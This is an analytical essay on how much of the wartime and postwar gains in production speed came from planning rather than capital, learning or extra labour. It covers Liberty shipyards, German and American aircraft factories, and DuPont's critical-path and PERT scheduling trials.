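The main weakness of these studies is that they measure a yard's capital by W, the number of ways, which hardly changed. Thompson found records in the National Archives showing that capital grew. At Calship, the original ways and their supporting facilities accounted for only about a third of the money approved. The Commission later paid for a bigger prefabrication plant, heavier cranes and more welding equipment. Because these additions came as the yard built more ships, Rapping's estimate of learning would have included their effect.

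Thompson (2001), the published version of the study, added the new capital data to the estimates. This reduced the estimated effect of doubling cumulative output from a 41% rise in productivity to a 22% rise. Capital investment accounted for up to half of the measured productivity gain, and lower quality for about 5%.

This split is approximate for several reasons. Thompson knew when the Commission approved money but not when the yards had the equipment working, so had to assume a rate of construction. Investment and experience also grew at similar rates, which makes their effects hard to separate with any regression. At Calship the correlation between their logarithms was 0.91. Experience may also have shown managers what to buy, in which case some of the benefit of learning would be counted as a benefit of capital. Admiral Howard Vickery, the Commission's vice-chairman, told Congress that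 extra spending often came from "everybody thinking of something new they wanted".

Thompson answers this last objection with the dates of contracts and investments. On 16 January 1942, Calship won a contract for 109 more ships, and the Commission approved $2.8 million for its prefabrication and welding facilities the same day. On 16 June, it won a contract for 60 more, and the Commission approved $1.9 million for cranes and welding equipment. The timing suggests that losses at sea and the expanding war prompted the investment. It doesn't rule out learning, though, since managers still had to decide what to spend the money on.

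In the 1997 version, Thompson went further and concluded from Calship alone that learning explained almost nothing, which was too strong. Thompson had left cumulative output out of the productivity equation and used it to help predict the capital stock, so any gain from practice would have looked like a gain from capital. In that version, 1% more capital appeared to cut the hours per ship by 1.6%, a suspiciously large effect. The 2001 estimates are more believable because they allow for both learning and capital.

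None of these estimates measures planning separately. If capital explains a full half of the productivity gain and quality another 5%, the remaining 45% must come from practice, better scheduling, and methods copied from other yards. In logarithms, 45% of the national rise of 122% is a factor of about 1.4, which is a rough guide to how much practice and organisation together could have raised output per hour of labour.

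### Ships from unfinished yards

Part of the early improvement came from finishing the yards. Vickery told Congress in August 1942 that it took about a year to put in a yard and "get really producing", which is within the range of the munitions plants described above. Yards began building ships before they were finished. Work on the Calship yard began on 10 January 1941, and it laid its first keel in May, while much of the plant was still under construction. In January 1942, a new yard in South Portland, Maine, was building four ships with three of its seven planned cranes working. Welders were building two of those ships largely by hand.

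Calship laid its twentieth keel on 14 January 1942 and finished the ship in 157 days. It laid the twenty-first two weeks later and finished that ship in 119. Workers could not have learned that much in two weeks, and Thompson takes the drop as a sign that all the building ways now had access to the prefabrication shops. The 1997 accounts attribute the whole improvement over the first twenty ships, a 45% cut in hours per ship, to finishing the yard. This is an assumption, and practice must have saved some of those hours.

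Starting early still saved about ten weeks. Calship delivered its first ship at the end of February 1942. If it had waited a full year for a finished yard and then taken 119 days to build the ship, it would have delivered it in early May. Building the ship and the yard at the same time was a planning decision, but it also used a lot of extra labour. The first ship took 1.73 million hours, against 475,000 for the last. Most of the gain was therefore closer to crashing than to pure planning.

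### Fast welding and cracked hulls

According to Thompson's published count, over 13% of Liberty ships developed fractures. Some were minor, but others endangered the ship. The most notorious failure involved a tanker rather than a Liberty ship. The *Schenectady* broke almost in two in calm water at its dock in Oregon in January 1943, a day after the yard finished it.

At Calship, 63 of the 306 standard Liberty ships eventually fractured. Thompson compared the hours of direct labour spent on each ship with its later history, allowing for its time in service. Among ships begun before May 1943, the predicted chance of a fracture rose from almost nothing at 1.25 million hours to about one in three at 350,000. Design changes that spring cut the risk for the fastest-built ships to about one in ten. Fewer hours still predicted a higher risk of fracture when Thompson also allowed for the date of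 construction.

Haste and new methods were among the likely causes of the cracks. Yards paid bonuses for fast work, and some welders dropped unfused metal into a joint and covered it with a thin weld. Early in 1942, the American Bureau of Shipping, which coordinated inspections, had told yards to put early completion ahead of full durability. Naval Gazing puts more of the blame on design flaws that let cracks start and spread.

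The effect on productivity was still small. Thompson estimated that the losses from fractures in Calship's ships, including repairs and months lost at sea, never exceeded 3% of the hours that the first ship had needed. The estimates rely on guesses about how long a typical repair took, but assuming longer repairs hardly changes them. The extra speed was probably worth the fractures for a country losing ships to submarines.

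### Where prefabrication belongs

Prefabrication is both a planning idea and an investment. Builders do in parallel, before the keel is laid, work that they used to do in sequence afterwards. Its success was uncertain beforehand. Henry Kaiser, the contractor who ran several of the largest yards, credited prefabrication after his Oregon yard delivered a ship in 48 days, but told Time, "I didn't know whether it would work".

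But a yard can prefabricate only what its cranes can lift. The manager at South Portland reported in January 1942 that the yard was already assembling as much as it could in advance, but was limited by unfinished facilities and areas without cranes. The yard had done the planning but could not get most of the benefit until it had the equipment. Among seven large yards that Thompson compared, the four with above-average productivity had an average of 41 tons of crane capacity per way, against 27 tons for the other three. Equipment alone was not enough either, since Bethlehem-Fairfield in Baltimore had the most machinery per way of the seven, by value, and was one of the less productive.

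The South Portland letter suggests that planning sped up a new yard only modestly until the equipment arrived. Copying methods between yards is a better example of a gain from planning, because it cost almost nothing. Vickery travelled from yard to yard telling managers what other yards were doing better. Nobody has estimated how much time this saved.

### The *Robert E. Peary*

Kaiser's Richmond No. 2 yard in California launched the most famous Liberty ship, the *Robert E. Peary*, on 12 November 1942, 4 days and 15 hours after laying the keel. The yard was averaging almost 50 days a ship at the time. The *Peary* began sea trials three days after the launch.

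Crews did much of the work before the keel was laid, when the measured build time began. Bourneuf records that they had already prefabricated 61% of the ship and completed 152,000 feet of welding, leaving 57,800 feet to weld on the ways. They had combined about 250,000 parts into 97 pieces, some weighing over 100 tons, and the cranes lifted one every 69 minutes. The deckhouse was installed with its clocks and signal flags already in place.

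The yard also gave the *Peary* priority for labour. Richmond No. 2 had 12 ways, so a typical ship would have used about a twelfth of the yard's workers. As an illustration, if each ship needed 500,000 hours of labour and the yard finished 12 every 50 days, it would have used 120,000 hours a day. Completing the last 39% of the *Peary* in under eight days would have taken about 26,000 of those hours each day, more than a fifth of the total, so the yard could not have treated all 12 ships this way at once.

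The country also lacked the steel and engines to launch a ship from every way every five days. The Liberty yards had 159 ways, so that pace would have meant about 11,600 ships a year, against the 1,238 delivered in 1943. Each ship needed 3,425 tons of hull steel, according to SS John W. Brown's *The Yards That Built Liberty Ships*, so the yards would have needed about 40 million tons a year. That is roughly two-thirds of the carbon steel that the War Production Board expected to have for all uses, at the rate of late 1943. *Time* had put the needs of the whole merchant programme at 6 million tons a year. Hendy Iron Works, which powered about one Liberty in three, made an engine every 40.8 hours, according to Marine Link, and would have had to work about 18 times as fast to keep supplying that share.

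Steel was already limiting the programme before the *Peary*. In July 1942 the Commission cancelled a large shipbuilding contract with the boatbuilder Andrew Higgins. According to Naval Gazing (2021), the Commission defended the decision to Congress with evidence of the steel shortage.

A planner can speed up one project by giving it the best crews and the next delivery of steel while other projects wait. A top priority rating worked the same way when few contracts had one. To speed up every project, the planner has to find unused time or materials, or add capacity. A record like the *Peary*'s therefore shows how fast a yard could build one ship with everything ready beside the berth, but it is weak evidence of how fast yards could build a whole fleet.

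Later results fit this. The next-fastest ship from Richmond No. 2 took 25 days from keel to delivery. The programme's monthly average did not fall below 50 days until August 1943, nine months after the *Peary*'s launch, partly because new, slower yards were still joining.

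## Aircraft factories in Germany and the United States

German arms production kept growing while Allied bombers were attacking the factories, and for decades historians gave much of the credit to Albert Speer, Hitler's architect, who became armaments minister in February 1942. According to his ministry's index, arms output had more than tripled by July 1944. The statistician Rolf Wagenführ estimated after the war that employment in arms factories had risen only 30%, which implies that each worker was producing 2.3 times as much. The economist Nicholas Kaldor called Speer's administration "the single great success which the German war economy can record". If reorganisation caused the rise in output per worker, it would be one of the largest gains from planning anywhere.

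Aircraft made up about 40% of German arms production, and auditors kept detailed records on the firms that built them. The American government kept similar records on its own aircraft plants.

### Speer's measures and his index

*Demystifying the German "Armament Miracle" During World War II* (Budraß, Scherner and Streb, 2005) lists the reforms that historians usually credit to Speer. His ministry cut the number of weapon types, so that factories could make more of each, and allowed fewer small design changes. It stopped firms from polishing and lacquering parts when this didn't make a weapon more destructive. It also set up committees in which firms had to share their methods.

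In May 1942 the government replaced cost-plus contracts with fixed prices. A cost-plus contract paid a firm's costs plus a percentage of them, so higher costs meant higher profit. With a fixed price, the firm could keep at least part of whatever it saved. Most of these reforms would produce planning gains. Leaving off the polish instead lowered the standard, though probably without doing harm.

The index exaggerated what the reforms achieved. Speer's statisticians chose January and February 1942 as the base because output was low in those months, which also hid the growth between 1938 and 1940. They counted repaired aircraft as well as new ones, and they included weapons made in occupied countries even though Wagenführ's employment figures covered only Germany. Including foreign-made weapons probably had a modest effect. *The Wages of Destruction* (Tooze 2006) puts deliveries from France,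 Poland and other occupied countries at 9.3% of arms production in 1943. Removing all of these deliveries would reduce the growth that Wagenführ reported for 1942 and 1943 from 125% to about 104%.

The choice of starting point matters more. *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II* (Scherner and Streb, 2016) revised the figures for the whole arms industry and found no break in 1942. Output grew throughout the war except in 1941, when both output and productivity fell. Scherner and Streb attribute the drop to short-term disruption from new equipment and from moving work to other firms. Some of the increase under Speer was therefore a recovery that would probably have happened without him.

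### What the auditors recorded

Budraß and colleagues used the annual audits of seven firms that together made up about half of the German aircraft industry. The table gives average growth rates for these firms.

| Annual growth | Before 1941 | 1941 | After 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added per manual worker | 17.3% in 1938 and 1939, 9.2% in 1940 | 6.0% | 3.5% in 1942, 3.7% in 1943 |
| Buildings and equipment | 18.3% | 16.3% | 8.3% |
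| Manual workers | 24.5% | 12.9% | 9.7% |

Productivity rose by 59% in the four years before Speer took office and by 7% in the next two. After 1941, the firms increased output mainly by adding people and equipment.

The German authorities forced many of those people to work. By September 1943 more than a third of the employees at Junkers, the largest firm, were foreign civilians, many of them forced laborers. At Heinkel's plant in Oranienburg, near Berlin, concentration camp prisoners' share of manual workers rose from 11% in September 1942 to 53% in March 1944.

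The productivity figures understate the gains under Speer, however, because they measure output at the prices the state paid, which were falling. Labour hours per aircraft avoid this problem. In October 1939 three of the firms needed an average of 100,000 hours to build a Ju 88, a twin-engined bomber designed by Junkers. By August 1941 they needed 15,317. Junkers alone needed about 7,000 by the autumn of 1943. Hours therefore fell by a factor of 6.5 in the 22 months before Speer's time and by a further factor of roughly 2.2 in the next two years. Progress had slowed, but it was still much faster than 3.5% a year.

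### Why progress slows without anyone managing worse

Aircraft builders had known for years that hours per aircraft fall in a regular way as a factory builds more of the same type. The usual formula for this learning curve is

hours for the *n*th aircraft = hours for the first × *n*^(−*b*)

where a larger *b* means faster learning. Wolfram von Richthofen, later a senior official in the German Air Ministry, measured this in a doctoral thesis in 1929. Junkers had needed 21,400 hours per ton for the first aircraft of a series and 3,600 for the fiftieth. That gives a *b* of about 0.46, so each doubling of total output cut the hours by 27%. At Dornier, another manufacturer, each doubling saved only about 10%.

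Each doubling of total output also takes longer than the one before. A factory making 50 aircraft a month goes from its 50th to its 100th in one month, but takes 20 months to go from its 1,000th to its 2,000th. A learning curve therefore predicts the slowdown after 1941, which would probably have happened under any minister.

It is less clear who was learning. Junkers replaced so many people that new recruits made up about 40% of its workforce every year, and many can't have stayed long enough to become expert. Budraß and colleagues conclude that managers did most of the learning. The auditors at Junkers credited assembly lines and better production methods. Siebel, a smaller firm, cut the number of workers needed for final assembly of one Ju 88 from 9 to 2.2 between 1941 and 1943, again mainly by introducing assembly lines.

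If managers did the learning, a better planner might have reached the same layout sooner, but only by working out in advance what the managers learned from watching aircraft go through it. The Air Ministry already used the learning curve for forecasts, and it expected Junkers to need 25,000 hours for the thousandth Ju 88. The three-firm average later fell well below that, so even the specialists did not foresee how much they would learn.

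### The Ju 88 programme

The aircraft industry had adopted most of Speer's measures before the war. The Air Ministry switched to fixed prices in the spring of 1937. In May 1938 it chose the Ju 88 as one of its main weapons and told the firms it selected to adapt their plants and stop making their existing products.

Junkers acted almost as a government agency in running the programme. It directed materials and labour to the other firms, could overrule their production decisions, and gave them its designs and methods. Junkers made every major part of the aircraft, while smaller firms concentrated on a few, such as wings or tail units. The other companies resented the arrangement at first. The programme eventually built about 14,000 bombers. Budraß and colleagues found some evidence that Speer modelled the later committees on it.

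Fixed prices encouraged firms to cut costs, though not perfectly. The Air Ministry set a price for several batches at a time and lowered it after checking the accounts, so a firm earned most by cutting costs just after a new price took effect. Junkers may have held back some improvements until then. In 1942 the Ministry's planners apparently thought Siebel had nothing more to learn about making wings, but Siebel then cut its labour costs by about another quarter.

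The audits therefore suggest that Speer deserves little credit, but they don't show that the reforms were useless. The Air Ministry ran aircraft production largely independently of him until 1944, and its firms could not gain much from reforms they already had. Productivity grew fastest just after the Ministry introduced fixed prices and concentrated production on a few types. But the firms were also expanding their buildings and equipment by 18% a year and starting to build a new aircraft, which is when learning is quickest. No group of similar firms went without the reforms, so nobody can separate their effect from the effects of expansion and learning.

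The dates are more useful for judging how long a buildout takes. The Ministry made its decision in May 1938, and production did not run smoothly until around the end of 1941. Even with a central coordinator, shared designs and government priority, the programme took about three and a half years to reach that point.

### The cost of changing the plan

Heinkel's plant at Oranienburg shows how much bad planning could hurt productivity. In 1940 it had the highest productivity of the seven firms. It had been building complete He 111 bombers, but that year the Air Ministry told it to make Ju 88 wings instead. Workers who knew how to assemble whole aircraft had to learn to make wings for a different one, and many of the old machines were useless. By 1942 five of the other six firms had overtaken it. The Ministry then switched the plant to another bomber, the He 177, and about two years later to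 assembling fighters.

The arrival of thousands of prisoners in 1942 makes the later losses harder to interpret, but the decline had begun before that. Henschel, another of the seven, had a similar experience without Heinkel's dependence on prisoners. In mid-1943 the Ministry told it to prepare to build a heavy fighter, then withdrew the order when the conversion was almost complete. Henschel had to set up Ju 88 production again, which the Ministry cancelled in 1944. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard 1999) similarly found that only part of a firm's experience with one generation of an aircraft carries over to the next.

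Avoiding these switches would have been a gain from better planning, but the war made some of them unavoidable. By 1944 Germany needed fighters much more than Ju 88s, so keeping production steady would have been efficient but would have produced the wrong aircraft.

### The Fighter Staff of 1944

The best evidence for a sudden gain from reorganisation comes from later in Speer's tenure. In the last week of February 1944, American bombers attacked all the main German aircraft factories. The Air Ministry then agreed to share control of production with Speer's ministry through an emergency body, the Jägerstab (Fighter Staff). Monthly output rose from 1,323 aircraft in February to 3,538 in September. Total airframe weight, a better measure because fighters are small, doubled between February and July.

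Labour and materials also changed, so the jump soon after the reform may not have come from planning alone. Tooze reports that a 72-hour week became normal across the aircraft industry. A factory that had previously averaged 58 hours, as Junkers did in 1940–41, would have gained about a quarter more labour from the same workforce.

The Fighter Staff also relied on terror. Its leaders toured the factories in a special train and punished managers on the spot. Erhard Milch, the Air Ministry official who helped run the Staff, said that foreign prisoners who refused to work should be hanged in their own factories. Aircraft firms were already using 36,000 concentration camp prisoners, and the SS hoped to supply 90,000. By that summer, according to one estimate, camps produced 35% of the output credited to Messerschmitt's fighter plant at Regensburg. At least 20,000 people died at one of those camps,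 Flossenbürg, and its subcamps.

Other industries gave up resources too. Speer told journalists in June 1944 that the recovery was so quick because his ministry had moved capacity from tanks to aircraft. The Fighter Staff had first claim on materials and transport, and it drew on steel reserves that Speer's officials had hidden from their own planning office. A shipyard built the *Robert E. Peary* quickly in a similar way, by letting other ships wait. The effect on tank production is hard to measure. Tank output did not peak until late 1944, so the transfer may have slowed its growth without reversing it.

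Much of the increase was also already under way. Even the simplest fighter took six months to make from raw material, so the Fighter Staff's measures could not have had their full effect before August. The Air Ministry pointed out that it had obtained 560,000 workers in 1943 and had begun expanding engine production. It had an interest in claiming the credit, but the six-month lag supports its case. Quality probably suffered as well. Gallant concludes in *The Effects of Poor Quality Assurance During German Aviation Manufacturing* that unskilled labour on assembly lines made German aircraft worse.

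Ending the rivalry between the two ministries probably produced some gain from better planning. In autumn 1943 the Air Ministry proposed building 5,390 aircraft a month by July 1944. Speer's officials called the target impossible, then adopted an almost identical one after they gained control. If a single authority had settled the dispute in 1943, the extra fighters might have arrived months earlier. Nobody has estimated how large that gain would have been.

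### Did orders make American plants more productive?

American aircraft production grew even faster. From January 1942 to the wartime peak, the number of aircraft produced rose by a factor of about 3.5, while hours worked and factory floor space each rose by a factor of about 2.5. On a log scale, the extra labour and space account for roughly three-quarters of that growth. When output is measured by weight, the productivity gain was much larger, around 250%, because the aircraft were getting bigger. By this measure, productivity contributed at least as much to growth as the extra inputs did.

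Learning curves can't show what caused the gain. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023) found that plants which had built more aircraft were already more productive the year before. The government probably sent orders to the plants it expected to deliver, so high productivity could have led to more experience rather than the other way around.

To get around this, Ilzetzki needed changes in orders that were unrelated to how good a plant was. The study covers 61 plants making 83 models and sorts the models into six broad types, such as bombers, fighters and trainers. For each model at each plant, Ilzetzki predicted demand from the monthly output of every other production line making the same type. The military chose between types mainly on strategic grounds. In August 1943, for instance, it lost 60 of the 376 bombers it sent to raid Schweinfurt, which was beyond the range of escorting fighters.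 After that, it was convinced that bombers needed escorts, and any extra orders that fighter plants received as a result were unrelated to their efficiency.

Ilzetzki then compared changes in productivity between production lines over the same months. When demand for a plant's aircraft rose by 1%, its output per hour rose by about a third of a percent within a year. Total factor productivity, which also accounts for floor space, rose by a similar amount. If the relationship held for large changes, doubling orders would raise productivity by about 26%.

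The effect was larger in plants that were already busy. Ilzetzki measured how much of the day and week each plant was running at the start of the war. In the busier half, output per hour rose 60% more in response to the same increase in demand, and total factor productivity rose about twice as much. The busier plants tended to be older, but the difference remained after accounting for age. Ilzetzki argues that a manager with spare capacity can add a shift, but one without it has to find a better method.

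This doesn't settle how much came from experience, because current orders and accumulated output moved together too closely for Ilzetzki to separate their effects. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, tried to separate them with data on more than 500 American military products. They attribute about half of the fall in costs to experience with the particular product and half to a trend over time that all products shared. That trend could reflect better management, but also better machines or anything else that improved during the war.

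### How the busy plants coped

Before the war, American manufacturers built aircraft almost by hand. During the war, nearly half of the plants adopted some form of mass production. They arranged machines in the order of the production steps, made parts interchangeable, and timed the smaller assembly lines to feed the main one. Ilzetzki's research team traced these changes through newspapers and company reports. Plants that had built more aircraft were more likely to adopt the new methods a year later, but only if they were already busy when the war began. This evidence is suggestive, because the team could count only the changes that those sources reported.

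Plants also sent more work to subcontractors, whose share of the hours in a typical aircraft rose from 10% to 30%. Busy plants relied on subcontractors more when orders increased. Subcontracting gave plants access to workers in other towns, but many executives thought supervising it was more trouble than it was worth, so it may have raised output without raising productivity. When demand increased, absenteeism rose more in plants with shorter working hours than in those with longer hours, perhaps because managers in the plants with longer hours were already trying harder to keep people at work.

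Ilzetzki (2024), the published version, adds histories of individual plants. Boeing's Seattle factory is especially useful because its output stayed roughly constant from Pearl Harbor to the end of the war. Output per hour on the B-17 bomber rose by 240%, a factor of 3.4, while capital per worker rose by 60%. If capital is weighted at one-third, the extra equipment accounts for a factor of about 1.17, which leaves a factor of 2.9 to explain. Individual skill is an unlikely explanation, because most of the experienced craftsmen had left or become supervisors.

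Boeing's managers closed the central store for finished parts and kept only eight to ten days' supply beside the workers. They also divided the assembly area into smaller sections so that more people could work on the same aircraft without getting in each other's way. At Douglas's factory in Santa Monica, engineers introduced three-dimensional cutaway drawings that inexperienced workers could follow. Output per hour there more than doubled between 1942 and 1945 without a lasting increase in capital per worker.

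These are probably the clearest wartime examples of gains from better organisation and information, although Ilzetzki chose the cases as illustrations and the gains took years. The gains also depended on large orders. Car makers had used similar methods for decades, but aircraft firms had avoided them because the special tooling cost too much for small orders. A very good planner could have designed Boeing's wartime layout in 1938, but would have had little reason to pay for it.

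American firms made these gains under cost-plus contracts, so fixed prices may have helped in Germany but clearly weren't essential.

### Staffing new plants

New plants also had to find workers and keep them. Quit rates at American aircraft plants averaged 4% a month, but Ilzetzki cites a monthly rate of up to 50% at Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, near Detroit.

Bell's factory in Marietta, Georgia, began large-scale production of the B-29 early in 1944, about two years after the programme started there. Bell built hundreds of houses beside the plant, ran nurseries, and bused in workers from up to sixty miles away. Output per hour at the plant rose sevenfold between early 1944 and the end of the war. A planner can arrange housing and transport early, but both take labour and materials, so only part of any time they saved would be due to planning.

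## Critical-path scheduling at DuPont and in the Polaris programme

In the late 1950s the chemical company DuPont tried critical-path scheduling, then a new method, on work that its engineers were already planning in the usual way. The plants and technology were the same under both methods, so the trials come closer to isolating the gain from planning than the wartime records do. The US Navy developed a similar method for its Polaris missile, and gave the method much of the credit for the missile being ready years early.

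DuPont had about 50 construction projects under way at a time. Its design, purchasing and construction groups mostly made their own plans, and coordinators dealt with clashes as they came up. In December 1956 the company asked Morgan Walker, an engineer, to find a better way. Walker took the problem to Remington Rand, which had supplied DuPont's UNIVAC computer. James Kelley, a mathematician there, turned it into equations.

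### The network and the cost curve

Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, separated planning from scheduling, which managers had usually done together. Planning meant deciding which tasks a project needed and in what order, and scheduling meant putting dates on them. The planner draws each task as an arrow between two events, and asks what must come immediately before it, what comes immediately after, and what can go on at the same time. The planner also draws an arrow for any wait for a drawing or a delivery. Where one event must follow another with no work between them, the planner adds a dummy arrow that takes no time.

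If *y* is the duration of the task from event *i* to event *j*, the earliest time *E* and the latest time *L* of each event are

E_j = the largest value of E_i + *y* among the tasks that end at *j*

L_i = the smallest value of L_j − *y* among the tasks that start at *i*

and a task's float is L_j − E_i − *y*. This is the forward and backward calculation used for the small plant in the first section.

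Kelley's addition was cost. Each task has a normal duration *D*, at which it is cheapest, and a shorter crash duration, the least time it could take with more people or equipment. Kelley assumed that cost rises in a straight line between the two. If *c* is the cost of each month saved on a task, the cheapest schedule for a chosen finish date is the one that minimises

the sum of *c* × (*D* − *y*) over all tasks

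while keeping every task between its crash and normal durations, starting none before its predecessors end, and finishing on the chosen date. This is a linear programme, a type of problem that computers can solve exactly because the costs and the limits are all straight-line functions. The DuPont program began with every task at its normal length. It then moved the finish date earlier in steps, each time shortening the cheapest combination of critical tasks.

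Suppose the owner of the small plant, with its original 22-month schedule, can buy time on four of the six tasks.

| Task | Normal (months) | Crash (months) | Cost of each month saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment delivery | 12 | 9 | $400,000 |
| Foundations | 4 | 3 | $100,000 |
| Building | 6 | 4 | $200,000 |
| Installation | 3 | 2 | $300,000 |

Installation is the cheapest critical task to shorten, so the first month is saved there, for $300,000. Shortening the equipment delivery saves the next two months, which brings the finish to month 19 and the total extra cost to $1.1 million. The equipment then arrives just as the building is ready, so saving another month means shortening both the delivery and the foundations, for a combined $500,000. That brings the finish to month 18, the earliest possible, at a total extra cost of $1.6 million.

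A manager who crashed all four tasks as far as possible would also finish in month 18, but would spend $2 million. Spending shortens the project by four months, and planning avoids $400,000 of unnecessary spending.

The linear programme assumes that enough people and machines are available for whatever schedule it produces. In one case the schedule needed 27 mechanics when only 8 were available. DuPont's planners had to move tasks around by hand, and the critical path became about 20% longer.

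### Two plants on paper

The first test, in 1957, used the design for a small mixing and packaging plant that the engineers called the Fisher Works. They divided the project into 61 jobs. The computer calculated that they could cut almost a month from the schedule for a trivial rise in direct costs (labour, equipment and materials, but not overheads). Nobody timed the construction of a plant with and without the method, so this saving was calculated rather than measured.

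DuPont then chose a real project, $10 million of hydrogen and ammonia facilities at its Repauno works in New Jersey. Six engineers planned the construction alongside the normal scheduling group, but DuPont didn't use the engineers' schedules to run the job. Their network had 846 arrows, of which 393 were jobs, 156 were waits for designs or deliveries, and 297 were dummies.

The computer's schedule was two months shorter than the authorised one at no extra cost. Cutting another two months would have added only 1% to the variable direct cost, because only about a tenth of the jobs were critical. Kelley and Walker conceded that the first two-month saving might reflect rough estimates or padding in the official schedule. Removing padding shortens the forecast, but it shortens the project only if people would otherwise have used up the spare time.

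The mistakes that the six engineers found in the normal plan are better evidence. The computer identified only seven critical deliveries among the 156 waits, and the normal scheduling group had left three of them off its own list of critical deliveries. The group had also planned to bring in workers faster than the site had room for them, and noticed only after construction had begun. Kelley and Walker didn't estimate how much delay these errors caused, but an overlooked critical delivery can hold up a whole plant.

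The plan also went out of date quickly. Within two months about 30% of the design and delivery dates had changed, and DuPont had decided to do most of the subcontracted work itself. At that rate, only about a third of the original dates would still be right after six months. Kelley and Walker wrote in 1959 that updating the plan took a tenth of the effort of making it, but the cost table that Kelley and colleagues reconstructed in 1989 lists 150 person-days for re-analysing the project, against 280 for the first analysis. The reconstruction relies partly on memory, but if it is roughly right, keeping a large plan current took a lot of work. Updating small networks for all 50 of DuPont's projects would also have taken up to 350 hours a month on a UNIVAC I.

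### Shorter shutdowns at Louisville

The only trial that measured time saved on real work took place at DuPont's Louisville works, which made an ingredient of the synthetic rubber neoprene. The ingredient could explode without warning, so crews could do little or no maintenance while a unit was running, and the works shut its units down for overhaul many times a year. After the works switched to critical-path schedules, the average shutdown fell from 125 hours to 93, a cut of about 26%.

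Engineers prepared fewer than a dozen typical schedules in advance and chose the closest match before each shutdown. Most jobs turned out to be the same every time, although the engineers had worried that nobody could plan the work until a reactor was open. Since only a tenth of the jobs were critical, the rest usually had enough float to absorb surprises. The trial took only about 125 days of DuPont staff time, and the plant gained 32 hours of production at every shutdown.

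Kelley and Walker attributed the improvement "mainly" to better analysis, so other causes may have contributed. The engineers had asked foremen how long each job took and had worked out times for different levels of labour performance, and crews may have worked harder because of this attention. Practice is a less likely explanation, because the works had been doing these overhauls for some time. Kelley and Walker also forecast a further cut to 78 hours, but this depended on expediting and faster work on the critical jobs. Much of that cut would therefore come from crashing.

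The published result has no comparison with units that kept the old method, and by the end of 1959 both inventors were selling courses in the new method. The 26% is therefore best read as a generous estimate of the gain from better planning in a shutdown.

Shutdowns are also unusually well suited to the method. The crews work for one plant and have done most of the jobs before. The owner can stock the parts before the shutdown begins and needs no new site or building permit. Lost production costs so much that Louisville's planners ignored the cost of the work. Much of the schedule for a new factory goes to waiting for permits, drawings and machinery. Installation and testing are the work most like a shutdown, and in the small plant they take 5 of the 22 months. Cutting those 5 months by 26% would save about 1.3 months, or 6% of the total.

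DuPont did not make the method standard practice until 1968. Kelley and colleagues attribute the delay to a loss of interest after the chief engineer who had backed the method retired. That is plausible, but the delay also suggests that the gains on ordinary construction projects were not obvious to the managers running them.

### How much a better optimiser adds

By 1989 Kelley thought the linear programme had been mostly unnecessary. Kelley judged that a planner could get "90% of the value" by drawing the network intelligently and calculating early dates, late dates and float. Kelley based this figure on impressions from decades of consulting rather than on measurement, but the early trials give some reason to take it seriously.

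At the Fisher Works, one reactor was too big for the opening in the second floor, so the engineers decided to install it before putting the roof on. If their network had put the roof first, a computer would have found the best dates only for that worse plan. Kelley and Walker later set a similar problem in training classes, typically of 20 to 30 people, giving everyone the same 16 pipeline jobs and durations. Each class drew nine or ten different networks, which took between 270 and 380 hours. The shortest took 29% less time than the longest before any optimisation, although some of the short ones may have been impractical.

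The calculations matter more when crews are scarce. In 1960 Kelley and Walker experimented on a computer with the schedule for a submarine overhaul that needed 259 workers at its peak. A simple rule for assigning workers could reduce the peak by 25% with almost no delay, but a 42% reduction made the overhaul 14% longer. When they postponed key jobs with plenty of float until after the peak, the overhaul took less than 4% longer with about 40% fewer workers at the peak. Better scheduling therefore shortened the simulated overhaul by roughly 7–9% at similar staffing.

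Researchers call this the resource-constrained project scheduling problem. Each task has a known duration and needs fixed amounts of resources such as crews or cranes, and the aim is to finish as early as possible without exceeding the supply at any moment. The problem is hard because unused resources can't be carried over, so leaving a crane idle on Monday doesn't provide an extra one on Tuesday. Goncharov (2025) explains in *A hybrid heuristic algorithm for the resource-constrained project scheduling problem* that computers could solve the problem efficiently if resources could be carried over. As it is, exact methods may work only for small projects.

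Researchers compare their methods on PSPLIB, a public library of test projects, some with 60, 90 or 120 tasks. Goncharov combined a genetic algorithm, which builds new schedules from parts of good ones, with a search that repeatedly rearranges small groups of tasks. The program improved on the best heuristic schedules for 4 of the 90-task projects and several dozen of the 120-task ones. Researchers were still finding better schedules in 2025 for projects with far fewer tasks than Repauno's network had arrows.

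Simple rules fall short in a special case of the problem, the job shop, where each job has to visit a set of machines in a given order and each machine handles one job at a time. *Solving the Job Shop Scheduling Problem with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) compares simple rules with rules that neural networks learned from solved examples. The table shows how much longer each rule's schedules were, on average, than the best known schedules for a standard benchmark from 1993.

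| Jobs and machines | Random order | Shortest task first | Most work remaining first | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 jobs, 15 machines | 31% | 26% | 19% | 19% |
| 20 jobs, 15 machines | 34% | 33% | 23% | 17% |
| 20 jobs, 20 machines | 33% | 28% | 22% | 19% |
| 30 jobs, 15 machines | 35% | 35% | 24% | 16% |

Putting the job with the most work remaining first closes only about a third of the gap between a random order and the best known schedule. Replacing that rule with the best known schedule would cut the total time by a further 16–19%. The learned rule cuts the total time by at most 6%.

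These figures seem to conflict with Kelley's 90% because they start from a different baseline. Even a random job-shop schedule keeps tasks in the required sequence, so the planner has already drawn a correct network, which Kelley thought was most of the value. Job-shop benchmarks are also harder than most building projects in one respect, because every task competes for a machine. Better crane scheduling would not shorten a project whose critical path runs through a permit and a transformer order.

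The best known schedules also assume that every duration is exactly right. At Repauno, where nearly a third of the dates changed in two months, a schedule with no slack would have needed constant revision. For work limited by shared crews or machines, a better optimiser could probably save at most about 16–19% over a good simple rule, and in practice it would save less.

### PERT and the Polaris missile

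The Navy created its Special Projects Office in 1955 to build a submarine-launched ballistic missile. The office had to coordinate about 3,000 contractors and agencies. In February 1958 it began work on the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, or PERT. *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation*, the original paper on PERT, presents it as a way to measure progress, check existing plans and predict the effect of changes.

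PERT used a network much like DuPont's but allowed for uncertainty. The people responsible for each task estimated an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic duration. A computer turned these into an average and a spread, predicted when each event would happen, and calculated the chance of meeting the schedule.

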